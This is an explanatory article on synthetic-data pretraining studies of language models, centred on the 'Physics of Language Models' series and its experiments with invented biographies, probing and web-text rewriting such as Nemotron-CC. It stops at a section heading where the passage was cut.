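# Controlled synthetic pretraining experiments on language models (the "Physics of Language Models" studies)

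## What a controlled synthetic pretraining study is, and why it is compared to physics

A controlled synthetic pretraining study is an experiment in which researchers generate all of a language model's training text themselves, using a program that follows rules they set beforehand. The text may describe invented people, pose new word problems, or consist of strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. The researchers train a model on this text from scratch, test what it can do, and often examine its internal computations. Because they know every fact and rule used to generate the text, they can trace a success or failure to a particular feature of the text.

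The best-known work of this kind is a series of papers called *Physics of Language Models*. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, then at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, and Yuanzhi Li, of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), wrote the first in May 2023. The series had eight papers by 2026.

### Tokens, training and probes

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are short pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual name is split into several. At each point in a text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The small version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of the series relies on, has 124 million parameters.

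Training adjusts the parameters so that the predictions improve. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T and a model with parameters θ, the quantity to reduce is the average

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log₂ p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "born on October 2" and the model gave "2" a probability of one quarter. That token then adds 2 bits to the sum; had the model been certain of it, the token would have added nothing. The training procedure works out, for every parameter, which small change would lower L, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times. L measures only how well the model continues the text in front of it. Whether the model could use the same facts to answer a question does not enter the formula.

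Pretraining runs this procedure over a large body of text, starting from random parameter values, and produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with answers, so that it learns a task or a format.

Probing tests what information a model's activations contain. Activations are the numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model processes a text (768 numbers per token in the small GPT-2). Researchers freeze the model and train a separate, very simple classifier to predict some property, such as the employer of the person in the text, from these numbers alone. The classifier is usually linear, meaning that it takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can work out little by itself. If it predicts well on new cases, the activations must already contain the information in an easily readable form. That alone does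 not prove that the model uses the information when it writes its answer.

### Why natural data leaves causal questions open

Commercial models learn mostly from natural data, which is text that people wrote and companies collected from the web. If such a model correctly answers "Where was Lincoln born?", it may have stored the fact from a biography and recalled it when asked, or it may be repeating a question and answer that appeared together in the web text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) open their study of stored facts, Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, with this problem, which researchers call data contamination.

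Reciting a sentence and answering a question about it are separate skills. A model that has memorised "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, K.Y." will complete the sentence from its opening words, but may still fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in. Allen-Zhu and Li use the term knowledge extraction for answering a question about a fact that appeared in the pretraining data only in another form. To study it, they need to be sure that the question was not in the training data.

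Deleting the question from the web text and retraining would not give that assurance because, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, a near-equivalent could survive the filter, such as "Which city did Abraham Lincoln grow up in?", a French version, or one in broken English. The problem is worse for questions that require a step of reasoning. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ask whether a model can tell if Joe Biden was born in an odd year. The model could work this out from his birth year, 1942, and the fact that 1942 is even, but a web page may already discuss whether his birth year is divisible by 2.

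Mathematics benchmarks have the same weakness. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) discusses the worry that questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, have leaked into training data. Even without a leak, a model may have seen the same problem with different numbers, in which case we can't tell from a high score whether it reasoned or used a remembered template.

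Comparisons between finished models are also hard to interpret, because the models usually differ in several respects at once. If a large model from Meta's LLaMA family beats a smaller one from Mistral, the cause could be the training data, the architecture or the size. Even within one family, the effect of size is hard to interpret. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, note that LLaMA-70B scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge, while LLaMA-7B, a tenth of its size, scored 48.9%. We can't conclude from these scores that the larger model stores only 1.3 times as many facts. Chance also affects the results. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of the same series, reports that a different random start or ordering of the data can move the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models by 2 to 4 percent, which is at least as large as many of the gains researchers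 hope to detect at that size.

### A corpus of invented people

Text about invented people removes the doubt about contamination, since no web page can contain questions about them. For Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li wrote a program that generates 100,000 profiles, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The program picks the values at random, from 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible birth dates and from 100 to 1,000 options for the other attributes. It picks them independently, so knowing the university of Anya Briar Forger, one of the invented people, doesn't help predict her birth date. The exception is the city of work, which depends on the employer's headquarters.

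The program then turns each profile into a six-sentence biography, with about 50 alternative templates for each sentence. Anya's begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then covers her childhood in Princeton, her communications degree from MIT and her job at Meta. A synthetic corpus is text like this, which a program generates from rules the experimenter controls. To check that their findings did not depend on the stiff template prose, Allen-Zhu and Li also had a LLaMA model write freer biographies of the same people.

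Each person has six questions, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" In the main experiment, the model reads all 100,000 biographies during pretraining but sees no questions. It is then fine-tuned on questions and answers about half of the people and tested on the same kinds of question about the other half. By the time of the test, it has seen thousands of such questions with answers and has read the biographies of the people in the test, but it has never seen a question about them. If it answers correctly far more often than it would by always naming the most common value, it must be extracting the facts from the biographies. Only exact matches count as correct.

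Ye and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for mathematics. Their program generates word problems with step-by-step solutions, then removes the numbers and names from each solution to leave its pattern. They use a formula to assign each pattern a number from 0 to 22, train on patterns numbered below 17 and test on the rest, so no test problem shares its pattern with a training problem. They also test on solutions of 28 to 32 operations after training on solutions of at most 21. The harder version of the data allows at least 90 trillion patterns, and a model with about 100 million parameters is too small to memorise them one by one.

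Synthetic data also lets researchers measure exactly how much knowledge a corpus contains. A birth date that a program chose uniformly from 67,200 possibilities carries log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits of information, and summing over people and attributes gives the total. Nobody can calculate that total for Wikipedia with any precision.

### One ability and one factor at a time

The abstract of *Physics of Language Models*, a tutorial at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), states the general method, which is to divide "intelligence" into several dimensions and generate separate pretraining data for each. Part 1 covers language structure, Part 2 reasoning and Part 3 knowledge. Web text mixes all of these, often within a paragraph, while the synthetic corpora separate them as far as possible. The biographies require almost no reasoning. The word problems need no common sense,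 and their arithmetic is kept simple by using only whole numbers from 0 to 22 and starting again at 0 after 22.

To study each ability, the researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant. The tutorial's abstract lists the amount, type, difficulty and format of the data as things to vary. In the biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li change the corpus but keep the model and its training settings fixed. Each person may have one biography or several in different words, with sentences in a fixed or shuffled order, and with pronouns or the full name repeated. Combining these choices gives 16 versions of the same facts, and any difference in the model's answers must come from how the text presents them.

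Holding the rest constant can take some care. In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) study training text in which some solution steps contain a deliberate mistake followed by its correction. Because these solutions are longer, the researchers keep the number of training tokens the same across conditions, so a model whose text has more mistakes sees fewer problems.

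Small models make this many comparisons affordable. According to Allen-Zhu (2026), Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, one synthetic run of the Part 4.1 type takes about 10 to 128 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. Pretraining a model of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text took about 40,000 hours on the faster H200 and cost roughly $100,000. But when a small model fails, the reason might be its size. Allen-Zhu and Li addressed this in Part 3.1 by repeating their main negative experiment with 682 million parameters, more than five times their usual number.

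Synthetic data also makes it easier to check, by probing, how a model arrives at its output. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) argue in Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models* that interpreting how a model performs a task requires a well-defined algorithm for the task, whose steps can be compared with the model's activations. No such algorithm exists for most of the impressive things that language models do. They therefore chose context-free grammars, systems of rules that expand one symbol into a sequence of others, because textbooks give an exact (though laborious) method for analyzing them. Their program records which rule produced every part of every string, and a probe can test for that information.

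### The comparison with physics

The name of the series refers to this use of simplified conditions. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu compares them to frictionless planes and vacuum chambers, which let physicists find first principles by removing confounding factors. In pretraining, the factors to remove are noise, randomness and data contamination. He likens the resulting comparisons between model architectures to Galileo's experiment at the tower of Pisa, in which, as the story goes, balls of different weights fell together. He calls his approach an "atomic decomposition of intelligence" and uses five artificial tasks, chosen according to explicit design criteria, each meant to isolate one elementary skill.

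The studies also resemble physics in the kind of result they seek. The tutorial's abstract contrasts this work with benchmarking, which ranks particular models, and states the aim of finding "universal laws of all LLMs" (large language models), not just facts about one version of GPT or Llama. The most literal candidate for such a law is a constant reported in Part 3.3, about 2 bits of stored knowledge per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li call it a universal rule because every architecture they tried came close to it after enough training.

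The papers themselves limit the claim. Part 1 does not claim that its findings cover all context-free grammars, and it explains that the family it studies was chosen for a clean layered structure that gives clear probe readings. Ye and colleagues decline to say that their conclusions apply directly to models like GPT-4. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu hopes that the skills small models can learn from plentiful clean data may help predict which architectures will do well once the training of large models improves. Part 4.2 directly addresses transfer, the question of whether results from a synthetic corpus carry over to models that learn from natural data.

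### The series in order

The parts are numbered by subject, so Part 3 began to appear before Part 2. Tian Ye (Carnegie Mellon University and Meta) and Zicheng Xu (Meta) joined Allen-Zhu and Li for the two papers on mathematics.

| Date on the paper | Part | Authors | Affiliations | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li | Meta FAIR; MBZUAI | Context-free grammars |
| September 2023 | 3.1 | Allen-Zhu and Li | Meta FAIR; MBZUAI | Storing and extracting facts |
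| September 2023 | 3.2 | Allen-Zhu and Li | Meta FAIR; MBZUAI | Reasoning over stored facts |
| April 2024 | 3.3 | Allen-Zhu and Li | Meta FAIR; MBZUAI | Knowledge capacity |
| July 2024 | 2.1 | Ye and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon; Meta FAIR; MBZUAI | Solving word problems |
| August 2024 | 2.2 | Ye and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon; Meta FAIR; MBZUAI | Learning from mistakes |
| May 2025 | 4.1 | Allen-Zhu | Meta FAIR | Comparing architectures on synthetic tasks |
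| December 2025 | 4.2 | Allen-Zhu | Allen-Zhu Research (experiments at Meta FAIR) | Architectures at up to 8 billion parameters |

Part 4.2 is dated well before its publication. Allen-Zhu had released the code and results by December 2025, presented the findings in January 2026, and published the paper later that year. Most of the series has passed peer review. ML Anthology's index of his publications, *Allen-Zhu, Zeyuan*, lists Part 1 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Parts 2.1, 2.2, 3.2 and 3.3 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, and Part 4.1 at NeurIPS, all in 2025.

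Other groups now use the invented biographies, or others that follow the same pattern, in their own experiments. Some researchers have also tested the findings on existing models. In a later version of Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li cite work by Jiang and colleagues, who confirmed the paper's results on Llama-7B, a model Meta had pretrained on ordinary text.

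## Generated biographies: facts a model can recite but not answer questions about

In Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li used 100,000 invented people to test whether a model that can recite a fact can also answer a question about it. A model that had memorised the biographies almost perfectly answered few questions correctly until the researchers varied the biographies' wording and order. They argue that the model can answer only if it has linked each fact to the person's name.

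### One person in the data

The program builds full names from pools of 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names, and discards duplicates. It draws the birth city from 200 US cities, the university from 300 institutions, the major from 100 subjects and the employer from 263 companies. A random guess at any of these four attributes is right at most 1% of the time. A model could score 13.7% on the city of work by always answering "New York, NY", because that share of the companies have their headquarters there. The facts don't have to be plausible. Birth years run from 1900 to 2099, and one biography gives Carlos Jameson Stokes, born in 2088, a degree from Oklahoma State University.

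In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography of six sentences, which always come in the same order. The table shows Anya Briar Forger's biography, with the question that goes with each sentence.

| Sentence in the biography | Question |
|---|---|
| Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger? |
| She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. | What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger? |
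| She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | Which university did Anya Briar Forger study? |
| She completed her education with a focus on Communications. | What major did Anya Briar Forger study? |
| She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. | Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for? |
| She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. | Where did Anya Briar Forger work? |

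The program picks other templates for other people, but in the basic version the model reads the same text about Anya on every pass.

For the more natural version, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person's facts to a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and asked it for a biography of about 50 words, repeating the request until the text included all six facts. The order of the facts varies from person to person. In one example, Anya is a social media strategist who likes reading and travel, and a single sentence gives both her birth date and birth city.

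A template biography averages 73 tokens. For pretraining, the researchers join random biographies into 512-token sequences, each covering about seven people. Training runs for 80,000 steps of 96 sequences each, so the model goes through the corpus about 540 times. The researchers then fine-tune the model on questions about 50,000 of the people and test it on questions about the other 50,000.

### One biography per person

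After pretraining on the basic version, the model could read a biography up to the start of an attribute and predict the next token correctly more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, it answered questions almost perfectly about the people whose questions it had trained on, but its average accuracy was 9.7% on the other 50,000 people, whose biographies it had memorised just as thoroughly.

Allen-Zhu and Li tried a bigger model and longer training, but their 682-million-parameter model, with almost 7,000 parameters per person, still failed to answer questions about both the template biographies and the LLaMA versions after 1,350 passes over the data. In Part 3.3, they went up to a billion parameters and 20 million people, with similar results.

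They also varied the fine-tuning. For full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, they tried three learning rates and two settings of weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values) and kept the best result. They also used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains small additional matrices alongside some of them. Full fine-tuning may overwrite what the model learned earlier, but accuracy on the test people improved only slightly with LoRA, so forgetting can't be the main cause.

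In the abstract, Allen-Zhu and Li instead write that knowledge without augmentation may be memorised but not extractable, "leading to 0% accuracy". The accuracy for each attribute explains the difference. The fine-tuned model got 33% of birth dates right. Since the mean over all six attributes is 9.7%, the other five must average about 5%, and always answering New York for the city of work would alone produce about half of that. The 0% is a fair rounding for those five attributes but wrong for the birth date.

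The birth date has an advantage because it comes first in the biography. Only the person's name comes before it, so during pretraining the model has to learn to predict the date from the name, which is also what a question requires. Every other fact comes after at least one earlier fact, which the model can use as a clue.

### The same facts in different words and orders

If the fixed text is the problem, varying it should help. Allen-Zhu and Li produce 16 versions of the corpus by changing the wording, sentence order and pronouns, which they call knowledge augmentation. When the wording varies, for example, Anya "was born on" a date in one biography and "came into this world on" it in another. The table gives the test accuracy for the main combinations.

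| Biographies per person | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five with the same sentences, each in a different random order | 70% |
| Five in different wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five in different wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

All these models trained for the same number of steps. When a person had five biographies instead of one, each biography therefore appeared about a fifth as often, and each fact appeared about as many times in total. The improvement must come from variety rather than extra repetition.

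Changing the order raised accuracy more than changing the words (70% against 41%), and the two together brought the model close to perfect. Five versions are very few compared with the 50⁶ × 6! (about 11 trillion) biographies per person that the templates allow, by Allen-Zhu and Li's count in Part 3.3. Translating the biographies into French also raised accuracy, to about 40%. The LLaMA-written biographies and a small model with the Llama architecture gave similar results.

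Shuffling the order of the facts in each person's biography makes the model worse at answering questions. The model still sees each person only once, and the birth date loses the advantage of always coming first, since it now does so for only one person in six.

Other researchers have found the same dependence on variety with facts about real films. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) is mainly theoretical, but its experiments include a GPT-2 model pretrained from scratch on films and their directors, with several phrasings for each fact. After fine-tuning on questions, accuracy on films outside the fine-tuning set rose with the number of phrasings and the number of fine-tuning examples. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version of the invented biographies to study the order in which models acquire facts, and it also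 treats varied text as crucial for genuine knowledge.

### Where the model stores each fact

To find out why variety matters, Allen-Zhu and Li examined how early in a biography the model's activations contain each fact. In their method, position-based probing (P-probing), they recorded the pretrained model's last-layer activations at six places in a biography, each just before one of the attributes, where the text usually has a preposition such as "on" or "at". For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from the activations at each place. They trained on half of the people and also allowed a very small adjustment to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers.

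If the classifier can predict Anya's employer at the first place, where the text has given only her name and a few words such as "was born on", the model has linked the employer to her name. If the classifier can predict it only at the end of the biography, the model may be relying on the earlier facts.

For the model trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe predicted the employer's first token with 1% to 2.4% accuracy at the earlier places. Always guessing the most common first token would give 1.5%. At the place immediately before the employer, accuracy rose to 99.5%. Accuracy for the birth city rose from 5.9% at the first place to 100% at the second, just before the city itself. For the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe predicted all six attributes almost perfectly from the first place on, including the employer at 99.9%.

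With fixed biographies, the model can learn to predict a person's employer almost perfectly without linking it to their name. By the time it reaches Anya's employer, it has read her name, birth date, birth city, university and major, and pretraining gives it the same credit for predicting "Meta Platforms" whichever clue it uses. Birth date and birth city alone allow about 13 million combinations, so the pair is unique for nearly all of the 100,000 people, and the model can rely on these earlier facts instead of the name. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as flawed logic, in which the model infers from the birthday October 2, 1996 and the university MIT that the employer is Meta. A question gives only the name, so the model lacks the clues it learned to use. Fine-tuning on other people teaches it how to answer questions, but can't supply the missing link between Anya's name and her employer.

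Shuffling the order of the facts removes this shortcut. When Anya has several biographies in different orders, her employer sometimes appears after her major and sometimes after only her name. Her name always comes first, so the model predicts best by linking every fact to it.

The intermediate versions fit this account. With five wordings in the standard order, the probe at the first place predicted the birth city 44.6% of the time but the employer only 5.5% of the time. When a single biography repeated the full name, the probe predicted the employer about 53% of the time at the earlier places, since the name then stands next to every fact. With a single shuffled biography, the probe at the first place predicted the birth city 19.2% of the time, against 5.9% in the standard order, but this overstates the improvement. The birth city is the first fact in a sixth of the shuffled biographies,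 and there the probe is reading the token just before the answer. Those cases, plus guessing for the rest, give about 19%.

The probes also explain why the city of work was the hardest attribute to extract. The employer fully determines this city, and where the text names the employer first, the model links the city to the company instead of the person. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such links by grouping the sentences into three pairs, such as employer then city of work, and shuffling the pairs but not the order within them. The probe predicted the second fact in a pair much better once the text had given the first. More varied biographies weakened this dependence but did not remove it.

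A weakness of position probing is that the words just before a fact may carry information. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that the probe can predict the birth date better after a phrase such as "was born on", possibly because the model has attached the date to that sentence pattern. This may be why the probe predicted the birth month perfectly in the basic version, although the fine-tuned model got only a third of the dates right.

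For this reason they added a stricter test, query-based probing or Q-probing, in which the model reads only the person's full name between a start marker and an end marker. A linear classifier then predicts all six attributes from the activations at the end marker. Across versions of the corpus, its accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's answers, so fine-tuning could extract roughly what a simple classifier could already predict from the name alone.

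This agreement is a correlation across corpora, so it doesn't by itself prove that storing facts on the name makes them extractable. The celebrity experiment described below gives stronger evidence, because it changes how the model stores some people's facts without altering their biographies.

### When rote learning is enough

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, report what looks like the opposite result. They took models already pretrained on ordinary text, including the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and made them memorise 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother. Each fact was a bare string with a meaningless symbol in the middle, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 passes over these strings, they fine-tuned the model for one pass on 50 of the facts, using one ordinary wording of the question.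 It then answered 76% of questions about the remaining facts correctly.

More rote learning improved accuracy. In the book-author test, accuracy after fine-tuning was 38% with three passes of memorisation, 94% with six and 100% with twenty.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In a string like Gene Finley's, only the name and the symbol come before the answer, so the model has no earlier facts to use as a shortcut. It has to link the answer to the name and symbol together, and fine-tuning only needs to teach it that the symbol means "mother". The birth date in the basic biographies similarly comes right after the name. Wu and colleagues also started from models that already understood English questions, which could explain why they scored well above the 33% of Part 3.1. Their result refutes the broad claim that facts memorised word for word can never be extracted, but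 not the narrower claim that extraction fails when the model has linked a fact to something that the question doesn't contain.

### Models that see the whole text at once

The problem may come from processing text in only one direction. GPT-style models predict each token only from the text before it, so a fixed order of sentences affects them strongly. BERT, an encoder-only model from Google released in 2018, is trained to recover hidden words using the words on both sides.

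To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li let every token in their GPT-2 draw on every other token and trained the model like BERT. They selected 15% of the words at random and replaced most of these with a mask symbol. They trained it for 150,000 steps, nearly twice as many as the ordinary model. At test time, they followed each question with as many masks as the answer had tokens, which revealed the answer's length.

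The modified model did well on birth dates and majors but struggled with the other four attributes. Neither augmenting the biographies nor mixing questions into pretraining solved the problem, again because the model relies on the most convenient clue. When training hides the word "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA", the visible "WA" is a strong hint, so the model learns to link the city to the state and not to the person. The month, day and year of a birth date don't help predict one another, so the model has to use the name. Many majors are single words, with no neighbouring word that hints at them.

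### Mixing the questions into pretraining

Extraction can also succeed without any change to the biographies. In what Allen-Zhu and Li call mixed training, the model is trained from the start on both everyone's biographies and questions about half the people, then tested on questions about the other half. Accuracy reached 86.6% with one fixed biography per person, the same text that had led to 9.7%, and 77.7% with the LLaMA-written biographies. Knowledge augmentation made little difference with this method.

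The researchers tracked the model's accuracy on the two halves separately during training and found that it learned in an odd order. It first learned to answer the training questions, and then its predictions on those people's biographies improved. It caught up on the biographies of the other half only much later, and after that it began to answer questions about those people. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this with students who prepare for a test from past exam papers and turn to the textbook later.

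The order makes sense given the probing results. A question identifies a person only by name, so learning the answers forces the model to link facts to names for half of the people. It can then store the remaining biographies in the same way. Including more questions in the mixture gave higher accuracy on the test people, which supports this explanation.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the comparison on three models already pretrained on ordinary text: Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Qwen-3 (4 billion). They invented 10,000 people with six attributes each and wrote the biographies in a fixed order. They trained one copy of each model on the biographies and then the questions, and another on both together. Both copies memorised the biographies and learned to answer the questions they trained on.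 On questions about the held-out people, the copy trained on both together scored more than 38 percentage points higher. So having already learned English and its questions from natural text did not prevent the failure in these models.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They compared a model's activations just before it stated a fact in a biography with those just before it stated the same fact in answer to a question. If the two are similar, whatever retrieves the fact in one setting should work in the other. For one attribute, 76% of the people passed a similarity threshold after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. Recall generally failed below this threshold.

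They then cut the biographies short to see which words the Llama model relied on. When the model had trained on the mixture, a probe for the person's occupation that got only the name and the start of the relevant sentence was 81.6% as accurate as one that got the full preceding text. After two-stage training the figure was 47.8%, so that model depended much more on the sentences between the name and the relevant one. Position probing showed the same pattern in the small GPT-2 models. Zhang and colleagues point out that they tested only models of up to 4 billion parameters and only facts learned during fine-tuning.

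Mixed training is harder to use in practice than these results might suggest. In the main experiment, 80% of the training tokens came from questions and answers, but Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2% of LLaMA's training tokens came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They still recommend moving some question-and-answer data from fine-tuning to pretraining. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the usual training order, documents followed by questions, with the reverse. They also found that a model's accuracy on questions kept rising until it could predict the documents almost perfectly, but that training it this far made it forget some of what it had known before.

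### Well-covered people help everyone else

On the web, some people have thousands of pages about them and most have few or none. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 invented people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original 100,000, called the minority, kept their single shuffled biography. They pretrained the model on both groups and fine-tuned it only on questions about celebrities.

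Accuracy on questions about the minority rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% on the LLaMA-written biographies. The minority's text was the same as before and the fine-tuning contained no questions about them, so the change must have come from the celebrities' biographies. Probing showed that the model had now stored the minority's facts on their names as well. This is probably because the model uses the same parameters to store everybody's facts, so once the varied biographies have made it link facts to names for half the people, doing the same for the rest is the easiest way to store their facts.

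The celebrities' biographies help more when they resemble the minority's. The gain was smaller when the celebrities' sentences were shuffled but the minority's stayed in the standard order, and when the minority's biographies repeated the full name but the celebrities' did not. Adding other varied text was not enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities' biographies with 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles and books, which then made up half of the training text, the model's English improved but it still struggled to extract facts from the minority's biographies.

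This result helps explain why commercial models can answer many questions about people, despite the failure in the basic experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this ability to internet text, which repeats facts in different words and orders. Varied text about celebrities could also help models answer questions about people who appear on few pages, provided that those pages resemble the celebrities' pages. For rare but important facts in unusual formats, Allen-Zhu and Li advise rewriting the text before pretraining, which other groups have since tried on web data.

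### Two tests that complicate the picture

Changing the training procedure may, like rewording the text, prevent a model from memorising facts in a form it can't use. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) compares ordinary training on several paraphrases of each document with a modified method that uses only one version, for the same number of training steps. The tests include questions about invented biographies, which the models could not answer beforehand. The modified method clearly beat ordinary training on paraphrases during continued pretraining, and the two were about equal after fine-tuning on questions.

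*Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, shows that paraphrasing can also lower accuracy. Its developers inserted biographies into a training corpus of 100 billion tokens and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained one pair of models on paraphrased biographies, which GPT-4.1 mini wrote and a program checked for missing facts. When they tried to extract personal details from the models, as an attacker might, they generally had less success with the paraphrase models than with those trained on the original text.

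But an attacker who had only the person's name recovered the details more accurately from the 8-billion-parameter model if it had trained on paraphrases. This condition is the closest to the questions in Part 3.1, and the result is consistent with the idea that varied wording leads a model to link facts to the person's name. However, the effect depended on the form of the attack and the size of the model. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not write out the details itself when the test required it.

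## Rewriting real web text: does the biography result hold on natural data?

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small language model to rewrite rare but important text, since it can reword the text without knowing the facts. Their evidence comes from biographies of invented people. AI companies have since rewritten web pages on a very large scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the company DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rewritten text or gaining from it. But the evidence for these gains is mostly scores on general benchmarks, and a better score doesn't prove that rewriting made facts easier to extract.

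A direct test would train two models on the same natural corpus for the same number of tokens. One model would read only the original pages, and the other would read a mixture of those pages and rewritten versions of them. Both would then answer factual questions about the pages. The token budgets must match so that neither model trains for longer, and the rewrites must come from pages the other model also reads so that both models see the same facts. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese, uses a similar design. It fixes the budget at 10 billion tokens and controls the quality of the source pages and the rewriting separately. The larger comparisons in English meet only some of these conditions.

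### How Nvidia built Nemotron-CC

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia turned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into a pretraining dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens. About 4.4 trillion are original text with duplicates removed, and a language model wrote the other 1.9 trillion from pages in the archive.

Nvidia first sorted the pages by quality. Two earlier open datasets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, each rely on one classifier and discard about 90% of the text. Nvidia combined three classifiers. It trained two of them to imitate the scores for educational value that large language models had given to 460,000 pages, and took the third from DCLM. Each classifier sorted the pages into 20 ranked groups, and each page received the highest of its three ranks. To test how useful each group was, the researchers continued training a partly trained model on it. They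 then merged the groups into five quality levels, the highest of which holds about 13% of the tokens. They also stopped applying the usual hand-written filters to high-quality pages, because they had removed 18% of the good text.

The researchers used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to rewrite the pages. It paraphrased low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. It also paraphrased high-quality pages and turned them into question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages, textbook-like accounts of the useful knowledge, and lists of facts. The researchers first split long pages into segments, because the model left out detail when it received too much text at once. They did not check the rewritten text for factual accuracy, and they lacked the time and computing power to rewrite the medium-quality pages.

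The model wrote up to eight questions per segment, some of them multiple-choice, and the researchers added these and their answers after the original text. This resembles the mixed training of Part 3.1, which included questions in pretraining. A smaller dataset of 1.1 trillion tokens, Nemotron-CC-HQ, contains only the best original pages and these question-and-answer pairs.

### How much of the gain comes from rewriting

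Su and colleagues compared the datasets by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The dataset under test supplied 73% of the tokens, and the rest was the same mixture of books, code, scientific papers and other text for every model. They averaged the results of ten tests, mostly of common sense, reading comprehension and school-level science. The one that comes closest to measuring factual knowledge is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

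| Dataset | Average of ten tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 53.2 | 42.9 |
| DCLM | 57.0 | 53.4 |
| Nemotron-CC | 57.8 | 53.0 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 60.1 | 59.0 |

Nemotron-CC-HQ differs from DCLM in its filtering as well as its rewritten text, and Su and colleagues did not train a model on it without the question-and-answer pairs. They did test rewriting separately in two other pairs of models, again training each on a trillion tokens.

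| Training text | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Web text that includes low-quality pages | 52.5 | 48.2 |
| The same, with the low-quality pages rewritten | 54.0 | 47.1 |
| High-quality pages repeated eight times, with less of the other text | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| The same, with four of the eight repetitions replaced by rewritten text | 56.7 | 53.6 |

Rewriting added 1.5 points for low-quality pages and 0.9 for high-quality ones. Among the models trained without rewritten text, the one trained on more high-quality pages scored 3.3 points higher, so the choice of pages mattered more than the rewriting.

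Another experiment allows a rough estimate of how much rewriting contributed to the 3.1-point lead over DCLM. Su and colleagues trained a model on pages that their three classifiers had selected from 13 snapshots of Common Crawl, apparently without rewritten text. The model averaged 59.1 over the ten tests. (The paper prints 59.4, which leaves out MMLU, while the averages in the table above leave out Winogrande.) This suggests that better selection of pages explains about 2 points of the lead and rewriting about 1, but the comparison is loose because Nemotron-CC-HQ draws on 99 snapshots rather than 13.

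The last two rows of the table come closest to the biography experiment, because they compare verbatim repetition with varied wording of the same material. With the biographies, varied wording alone more than quadrupled accuracy, but here MMLU rose by 0.2 points. Su and colleagues trained only one model on each blend, and chance affects such scores enough that the 0.2 points could be noise, and perhaps the 0.9 as well.

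This is compatible with the biography result. Most facts that a general exam asks about probably appear on many web pages in different words, so a model trained on each page verbatim eight times still gets the facts in varied forms. Part 3.1 predicts a large benefit from rewriting only for facts that the corpus states in one way, and a general exam contains few questions about those. A multiple-choice test is also easier than the biography test, in which the model had to write out the exact answer.

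### Other comparisons of rewritten web text

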